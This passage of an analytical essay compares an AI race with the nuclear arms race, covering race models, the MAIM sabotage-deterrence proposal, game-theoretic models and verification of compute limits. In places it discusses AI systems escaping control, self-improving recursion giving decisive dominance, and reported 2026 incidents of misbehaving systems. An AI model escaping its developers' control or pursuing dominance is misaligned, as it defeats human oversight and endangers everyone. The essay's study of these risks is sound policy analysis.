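Both accounts also suggest that agreement is easier between equals. Zaidi and Dafoe say that control might have been possible if the two powers had had equal nuclear and conventional forces. Boudreaux and colleagues note that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. For AI, the best time to negotiate may therefore not be when one country is clearly ahead, because a country that is behind but expects to catch up has good reason to wait, as Stalin did. Still, this is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

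### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition could lead AI developers to neglect safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. This AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

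A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The teams do not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.008. But it wins half the time, and a disaster is then 0.01 more likely, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the reduction, so both teams keep lowering their safety until it reaches 0.5, where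 the two are equal at 0.005. The chance of a disaster is then 50%.

With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it loses just 0.002 from the same cut. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80%. In general, when the teams know nothing about capabilities, they choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that is more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

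More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also increases the risk. Whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67% in the example with two teams, and from 80% to 83% with five. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a strong rival just behind has to take fewer too to stay in front. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

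However, extra teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. The winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that can take precautions without falling behind. For example, with *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Making every team's capability public can also be safer than each team knowing only its own, if enmity is low and capability matters little.

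The race against Germany suggests another qualification to the result about knowledge, which is an average over many possible races, including some with a clear leader. In the example with two teams, a quarter of races have a lead above 0.5, and in those races a leader who can see the gap takes more precautions than one who knows nothing. If the Americans had known how far behind the Germans were, they could safely have slowed down. The model also assumes that the teams are racing, whereas fear of a rival whose progress nobody could see helped to start the Manhattan Project.

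AI firms in late 2026 are closer to the dangerous version of the model, because they publish their benchmark results and the leading systems are often nearly level. But the model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, and that cutting corners makes a team faster. The race for the bomb continued after the United States succeeded, and the Soviet Union built its own four years later. If coming second in AI is also tolerable, developers have less reason to take risks.

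Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and reducing their number by merging them. The plan in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have gone furthest in this direction by putting all the dangerous work under one authority.

Making the technology safer may not help, because developers may respond by deploying it sooner, as in the race model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz reviews. Suppose a firm plans to release a system with a 10% chance of a serious accident, and safety research then halves the risk of any system it might release. If the firm responds by releasing a year earlier, when the risk would have been 24% without the research, the chance of an accident is 12% instead of 10%. Research that reduces how much precautions slow a team down is more promising, at least in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where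 it always lowers the risk.

### Would a lead in AI last?

According to Hatz, Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and expects leaks to keep AI rivals close behind, even if security is as tight as it was at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory. He therefore rejects plans that postpone safety work until just before powerful AI arrives.

Leaks could matter more for AI than they did for the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials. Fuchs passed on information about the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who copies a trained model has the finished product, although he still needs chips to run it and to train a better one.

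A government might try to gain a lead by spending far more than anyone else. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas argue that the success of such a project depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. They argue that even 40% of American GDP, spent from 1932, would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, because physicists did not yet know what the parts were. By 1942 they did, and money could speed up the remaining work, which included enriching uranium and designing the explosives.

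Levin and Maas call the equivalent period for AI a runway. They thought AI had most likely not reached one, partly because no laboratory had attracted even multibillion-dollar annual funding. That evidence is out of date, since private spending on AI has gone well past the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak, which was about 0.4% of GDP, or some $80 billion a year when they wrote. This suggests investors now believe money can buy progress. It also makes a Manhattan Project for AI harder to imagine, at least as they define it, with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. A government could more easily take over the firms' chips and staff, but this would give it a smaller lead over what the firms could do by themselves.

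The main reason to think AI will be different is that a lead might grow. A stock of bombs does not help much in designing the next one, but an AI system that is good at research could help build its successor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, though they oppose racing. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, can speed up AI research, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and the first country to have AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

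People who favour racing see the choice this way. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer holding back together to racing together. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but the American monopoly is evidence about how much better it is to race alone than to hold back together. Racing alone gave the United States a four-year head start but little control over the Soviet Union. If a lead in AI is also temporary, the winner gets less than a lasting lead would give it, and the loser can recover.

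A lead in AI would grow only if AI sped up the leader's research by more than copying and theft helped its rivals. The nuclear case offers little guidance on this, because nuclear weapons did not speed up the research that produced them. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that further nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

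It may also be hard to tell when someone has pulled ahead. In 1949 British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive material from the Soviet test. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The essay argues that there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. Even the developers might take time to agree on what they had built, and a rival government would have to decide whether to intervene with less information than the developers had.

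## Would rival AI powers deter one another?

After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to stop the other from using nuclear weapons by threatening to use its own. This is deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. Some writers on AI have proposed that states similarly threaten to sabotage any rival's project that comes close to building superintelligence. The proposal's name is based on the nuclear case, but it works differently.

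### Why nuclear deterrence needs a second strike

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to hit back. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads, with 500 on missiles in underground silos, 100 on bombers and 400 on submarines. An enemy strikes first and destroys 90% of the silo missiles, all the bombers and the half of the submarines that are in port. The state still has 50 warheads in silos and 200 at sea. If 80% of these reach their targets, 200 warheads hit the attacker's country, enough to destroy its large cities.

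Better aim would not help the attacker much. Even if the attacker destroyed 99% of the silo missiles, the state would still have 205 warheads. If all 1,000 had been in silos, only ten would have survived. This is why both superpowers kept missile submarines on patrol.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither gains by attacking. A leader who receives a doubtful warning can wait for better information, because the country's missile submarines would survive an attack and could still retaliate.

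The Cold War was less safe than this suggests. In November 1979 computers at the American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

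No nuclear war followed, but that is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of one had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without one would still have been about two in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). The Cold War therefore shows only that deterrence can last for decades.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The rival powers in their argument are states, even though firms build the AI.

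They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might develop new weapons quickly enough to dominate everyone else, and might even find a way to block nuclear retaliation. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals could perish along with it. Either outcome would be so bad that the rivals would risk a conflict to stop the project. Knowing this, the leading state would slow down or negotiate.

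The rivals must also be able to stop the project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that they currently can. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A rival would escalate in steps, starting with covert sabotage that spoils training runs, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the developer a chance to back down and lets the rival find out whether those measures are enough.

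The main red line, the step that would provoke sabotage, is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves rather than assisting people. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it the most plausible way for a small lead to become decisive.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this standoff to be safe if states do nothing to manage it. They want governments to say in advance what they would attack and how they would escalate. They also want developers to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and not to fortify them in ways that a rival would find threatening. Inspections could later replace much of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that this arrangement would last for some years, until states can move to one they can verify better.

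### How far MAIM resembles MAD

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and find that four are missing for MAIM and three are doubtful. The right-hand column below gives the answers that MAIM's defenders have given, or could give based on what they have written.

| Condition for MAD | Does MAIM meet it? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
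| A clear red line, namely a nuclear attack | No. AI improves gradually, and no step is unmistakable | Fully automated AI research is a red line, and even a vague line can deter |
| Each side can see an attack coming | No. A state may hide a project, or a rival may misjudge it | Large data centres are hard to hide, and states can agree on inspections |
| Each side knows who attacked | No. AI could imitate another country's methods | Sabotage can deter whoever carries it out |
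| The means to retaliate survive a first strike | Unclear | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Unclear. A developer could rebuild or move its training elsewhere | Laboratories are insecure and chip supplies are fragile |
| Weapons stay under control | Unclear. Advanced AI might escape control | This gives even allies a reason to worry about the project |
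| Both sides understand the situation | No, or not yet | Security officials already watch AI, and norms will change |

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important answer is that MAIM is preemption. A nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a rival disables an AI project before the developer can use it. It therefore doesn't matter whether the rival could retaliate later, or whether the developer learns who did the damage. They are right on both points, and Wildeford and Delaney are wrong to test MAIM by these requirements.

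But a state that relies on preemption may have to carry out its sabotage, whereas a nuclear-armed submarine can deter for decades without firing a missile. If the sabotage fails, there may be no time for another attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites, probably because years of threats had not persuaded Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both have them.

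Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready for one at all times. Making missiles harder to destroy therefore made everyone safer under MAD, but making a data centre harder to destroy under MAIM could alarm a rival, because it removes the rival's means of stopping the project.

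It is also unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training AI is now normal, while bombing a data centre is not. They add that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would take an enormous risk by sabotaging an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same policy to argue that vague threats work. They say nobody has brought down the American power grid, although the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. Both arguments could be correct, but if vague American threats deter cyberattacks, they would also help to deter sabotage of American AI.

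### Could a state tell when to act?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis accepts that states will act when a rival tries to build superintelligence, but he thinks fully automated AI research makes a poor red line. (MIRI favours an international halt to superintelligence development.) AI already helps researchers, and he expects that help to grow smoothly, so a developer could move towards full automation in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. The skills involved are also general, so a model trained to write better software will usually be better at AI research too.

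A rival that waited until this point to act would have very little time. Abecassis cites people who think a recursion could go too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. If they are right, a rival might still have time to try the lower rungs of the ladder, but only if it notices the recursion early.

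Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to attack for doing it. The state could threaten targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or power stations, but that would be blackmail on a much larger scale. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that greater transparency would let states set earlier and more precise red lines. That would help once inspections exist, but it doesn't explain how the first inspection would happen. Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would forgo, or at least delay, some of the benefits of advanced AI.

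Jason Ross Arnold describes the visibility problem in more detail in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese firm DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had built for considerably less than American frontier models cost. Research also takes place at many sites, and breakthroughs may come quickly. Spying is itself dangerous, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got can often steal the research too.

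Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a race for superintelligence, but China is only planning a national cloud-computing service. In another, American spies miss a new kind of model, and China reaches superintelligence first. If each government fears that the other is about to attack, each also has a reason to attack before it is sure.

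Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They have a point, since a frightened government could attack a data centre without having heard of MAIM. The policy would help only if agreed escalation ladders and red lines calmed that government more than constant preparation for sabotage alarmed it. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, expect the alarm to be greater, with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. There is no direct evidence for either view, because no government has announced such a policy.

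AI firms disclosed several incidents with their own systems in 2026, and some paused training or testing. These events made the dangers of AI easier to see but did little to clarify a red line. The firms decided what to publish, and a foreign government can't learn from a report about a misbehaving system how close a laboratory is to automating its research. Mazarr had predicted a series of separate dangers from misuse and loss of control, rather than one moment when a country pulls decisively ahead. He also thought that neither Washington nor Beijing saw such a moment coming. The incidents fit his forecast, though they don't rule out a sudden leap later.

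### When sabotage happens without deterrence

Two inequalities show what MAIM needs in order to work. A rival that weighs the costs and benefits will sabotage a project when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *E*,

where *p* is the chance that the project would bring dominance, *q* is the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* is the rival's loss if someone dominates it, and *E* is the expected cost of escalation. A developer that expects sabotage will continue when

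(1 − *q*) × *W* > *I*,

where *W* is the value of finishing the project and *I* is the investment at risk.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the developer became dominant, the project has a 30% chance of bringing dominance, and sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping it. The rival expects to gain 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18 from an attack, so it attacks if it expects to lose only 10 from escalation. Suppose also that a finished project is worth 30 to the developer, which has 5 of investment at risk. The project has a 40% chance of surviving the attack, so continuing is worth 0.4 × 30 = 12, which is more than the 5 at risk. The threat of sabotage therefore doesn't deter the developer from building, and the rival attacks.

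With the other numbers unchanged, the outcome depends on how well sabotage works:

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Rival | Developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Does not attack | Continues | The project goes ahead unopposed |
| 33% to 83% | Attacks | Continues | Conflict without deterrence |
| Above 83% | Would attack | Stops | Deterrence |

These numbers are invented, but the wide middle range does not depend on any unusual assumption. Sabotage only has to work fairly often to justify an attack, but it has to work nearly every time to deter a developer that wants a very large prize.

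The available evidence suggests that sabotage would not stop a rival's AI project. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run is spoiled can return to an earlier copy of the model. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. He admits the sample is small. The players also weren't risking a real war, which could have made them either more reckless or less determined than real governments.

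Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, identified another weakness. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it gains little by giving in. In the second inequality, *I* should therefore include only what the developer could save by stopping. This amount shrinks as the project nears completion, because most of the money has been spent, so the threat is weakest when the project is most dangerous. If the developer could save only 1 instead of 5, sabotage would have to work about 97% of the time to deter it.

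Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and it might choose slower methods that are less likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. In practice, they don't believe that a state facing such a response would continue regardless. Protecting data centres raises the developer's costs and choosing slower methods lowers *p*, so both could prevent some attacks. But if a rival learns of the state's hostile intentions only after several rounds of sabotage, the two are already in a conflict.

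The rival could also threaten to punish the developer by attacking something other than AI. If the developer would lose another 8 from that, its total loss in the example would be 13, more than the 12 it expects to gain from continuing, and it would stop. But a wider attack would be more dangerous for the rival. If the rival's expected loss rose from 10 to 20, it would exceed the 18 that the attack is worth to it, and the developer might guess that the threat was empty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a related danger if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, because MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

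The danger of escalation also depends on what else is happening between the two countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. In such a crisis, each side might mistake sabotage of a data centre for the start of an invasion or of a wider attack.

Most of this work considers two countries, usually the United States and China, but a multipolar world would have more. If three rivals each made a separate attack with a 60% chance of success, the project would survive only about 6% of the time (0.4³ ≈ 0.06). Continuing would be worth about 2, less than the investment of 5, so the developer would stop. More rivals could make deterrence stronger. However, each would prefer that another took the risk of war, and if all waited, none would attack. There would also be more governments that could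 misread a harmless project.

### Does fear of a shared disaster help?

MAD works partly because a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for the side that started it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) uses a formal model to argue that the danger of losing control of AI would not restrain states in the same way.

In Tan's model, two players race to deploy AGI. It is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each of them *D*. The leader pays *I* to deploy, and in the simplest version it takes the whole value *V* if all goes well. Its expected payoff is

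π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

while the follower gets

−(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Leading is therefore better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose π is 0.8, *V* is 10, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. The leader expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and the follower expects −20. Each player would rather deploy than follow, even though deploying has a negative expected value. Tan calls this the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse. A nuclear first strike with the same numbers would also have an expected value of −13, but a state would choose to wait because waiting behind a secure deterrent has an expected value of about 0.

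This result depends on Tan's assumption that the race is already under way and the other player will deploy, which is why waiting is worth −20. If both players could be confident that the other would wait, each would get about 0, which they would prefer to −13. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the choice before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, exceeds the advantage of moving first. So a shared danger can help prevent a race, but it may not stop one that has started.

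This is also the best argument for something like MAIM. In Tan's game, players choose only whether and when to deploy. If they could also reliably stop a rival's project, holding back would no longer mean accepting the rival's AI. But the threat would have to be very reliable, as the inequalities show.

The same temptation appears in most other recent models. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as the earlier choice between racing and holding back. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes matters worse. The effect of repetition is a bad sign, because repetition often helps players cooperate in games of this kind. Conditions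 for cooperation appear only when the model includes shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. It finds four kinds of situation, depending on how far one state is ahead of the other and how bad they think a catastrophe would be. If they think it would be bad enough, neither state really gains by racing. In another situation, both would rather pause together than race each other, but each fears that the other would keep racing. The temptation to skimp on safety is strongest when the two are nearly level, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. What governments believe about the danger therefore matters a good deal, at least until they are committed to a race.

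### Making attacks less tempting

Some of MAIM's critics would protect AI projects instead of leaving them vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War and proposes making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and defend its data centres, keep up with its rivals, and join China in a formal promise not to attack each other's AI. He would also strengthen power grids, hospitals and other services so that no AI-assisted attack could cripple the country.

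If better protection reduced the chance of successful sabotage from 60% to 30%, the rival in the first example would expect to gain 9 and lose 10 by attacking. It would hold back, which would avoid a conflict but let the developer finish its project unopposed. That is a good outcome if, as Mazarr expects, superintelligence arrives in many small and uneven steps and never gives one country absolute power. But if a recursion could bring sudden dominance, protecting the project would take away the rival's last chance to prevent that dominance.

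The two camps therefore disagree mainly about *p*, the chance that a project brings dominance. Wildeford and Delaney think it may be low, partly because Chinese AI is close behind and theft could keep it close. They add that a state could probably protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate even against a superintelligent enemy. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that a recursion could still turn a small gap into a large one. He also counted theft as a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft would be less likely than a missile strike to start a war, but it would give another state a dangerous system.

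A leading state could also try to make its rivals less afraid of its success. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to dominate other countries, which would give them less reason to attack preventively. The options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave, using hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, and limiting who in the government may use the most powerful systems. Such measures would reduce both the chance of domination and the rival's expected loss.

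A state might drop its restraint once it was powerful enough to do so, and its rivals would know this. A government can also publish a model's rules while secretly running a different model. The most convincing signals of restraint are therefore hard to fake or hard to reverse, and foreign inspectors would need some way to check them.

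## Can limits on AI be verified as limits on nuclear arms were?

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. Inspectors have checked limits on nuclear arms for more than half a century, by weighing uranium, counting warheads and watching the gates of missile factories. Most proposals for an AI treaty would have inspectors check limits on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Their success would depend on what they could see from outside a data centre and how much governments would let them see inside.

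### How inspectors checked nuclear limits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, but they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. These members also had to accept safeguards, which are IAEA checks on all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes.

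Safeguards work like an audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds at each site. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, weigh and measure some of the material, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. They aim to notice in time if a "significant quantity" goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

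An audit misses whatever a government doesn't declare. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the IAEA learned its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places in countries that sign it and lets them take swabs of dust to look for undeclared work. Laboratory analysis of samples had already suggested in 1992 that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, although its government said it had done so only once.

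Washington and Moscow also limited their own weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and they destroyed 2,692 of them while the other side's inspectors watched. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one, so American inspectors could X-ray missile canisters leaving the plant.

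The START treaty of 1991 and its successor, New START, capped long-range weapons. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, identified by individual numbers, and notified each other when they moved one. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design.

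Inspectors could discourage cheating without checking every missile, because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. If one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner declared, and inspectors check 20 at random, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

But verification can only reveal cheating, and governments still have to decide how to respond. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

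### Germ and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, as Boris Yeltsin partly admitted in 1992. Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens. They also argued that inspections could expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's defences against germ weapons.

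Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, a job that ended in 2023, and they still visit ordinary chemical plants. Although the chemical industry is huge, inspection is possible because the treaty lists particular substances, some with almost no civilian use, and inspectors can test for them. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but it used sarin again in 2017.

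The contrast is useful for AI because both treaties ban a whole class of weapon and cover materials that civilian industry uses. The chemical treaty is easier to check because it lists things that an inspector can find and measure.

### When is arms control possible?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off in monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy plan an attack. A deal is possible only if the monitoring needed to catch cheating in time is no more than a state can allow without endangering itself.

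One of their cases is Iraq after 1991. To prove that he had given up his banned weapons, Saddam Hussein would have had to open places that also held the secrets of his personal security. His fear of exposing them had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on his government. The superpowers could allow more inspection, because an American who counted the missiles on a Soviet submarine in port did not learn where it would hide at sea.

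Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend this argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply armies and the civilian economy depend on it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises *m*. If the technology is widely used, close inspection exposes more secrets, which lowers *M*. A technology with both problems falls into what they call a dead zone, where arms control is unlikely to succeed. Germ weapons are close to this zone, whereas long-range missiles are easy to recognise and few civilian industries depend on them.

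AI as a whole looks like a clear example of the dead zone. The same model can write advertisements and help to plan an air raid, and banks, hospitals and armies use the same chips. An inspector might also steal the model, whereas theft is not a realistic risk when inspectors count warheads. Even the address of a data centre could help a rival considering sabotage.

However, a treaty could limit something easier to observe, such as the number of chips in a data centre. An inspector can find out whether a building holds 1,000 chips or 100,000 without reading any code, and satellites already show where the largest data centres are. *M* is therefore probably generous for counting chips but small for examining what runs on them. Another AI Frontiers essay, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.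 This requires no new technology, but it may be far more access than the United States and China would grant each other.

Governments can also make AI harder or easier to inspect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. They suggest that governments start tracking chips now, and offer tax incentives to universities and small firms that move their chips into large shared sites. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit and be less likely to come across secrets.

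### Chips compared with enriched uranium

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker is fairly hopeful that limits on AI could be verified. He studied how verification worked in several kinds of nuclear agreement, then asked what it would involve for AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. He thinks that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. The preparation includes inventing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. He also wants governments to set up an incomplete system early, so that they can close its gaps quickly if they later decide to.

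Sastry and colleagues support part of this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large amounts of it are detectable, outsiders can count chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and very few firms make the best ones.

The AI Frontiers essay on non-proliferation disagrees. It argues that AI has uses throughout the economy, contains no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium, and gains strategic value gradually, whereas a state either has the bomb or doesn't. The essay describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere.

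| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Ore is fairly common, but few countries can enrich it | Firms have made over 20 million |
| Detectability | Dust can reveal what a plant has enriched | Power use and heat give away large sites, but not small ones |
| Supply | A few enrichment plants, most of them owned or closely controlled by states | One Taiwanese firm makes almost all the most advanced chips |
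| Smuggling | Known cases involve small amounts | Reports describe large-scale smuggling to China |
| Substitutes | Plutonium | Better algorithms, so that the same result takes fewer chips |
| Copying | Impossible | Chips are hard to copy, but a trained model is easy to copy |

The essay is right about substitution and copying. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a treaty that counts chips would do little about stolen models or models that anyone can already download. Limits on compute are more useful for preventing the development of more powerful models than for recalling existing ones.

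The objection that AI's value rises gradually counts against copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tries to keep countries from getting even one bomb. It counts less against a treaty like New START, which capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, a number that marks no special threshold. If AI's value does rise gradually, a small violation also matters less. A state that hides 1,000 chips gains far less than one that hides 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for a bomb. But a small violation could matter much more if a modest amount of hidden compute were enough for AI to start rapidly improving itself.

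The argument about supply depends on how long chipmaking stays this concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. AI Frontiers expects this dominance to be temporary because Chinese firms have strong reasons to catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending American policy, so he was not a neutral judge.

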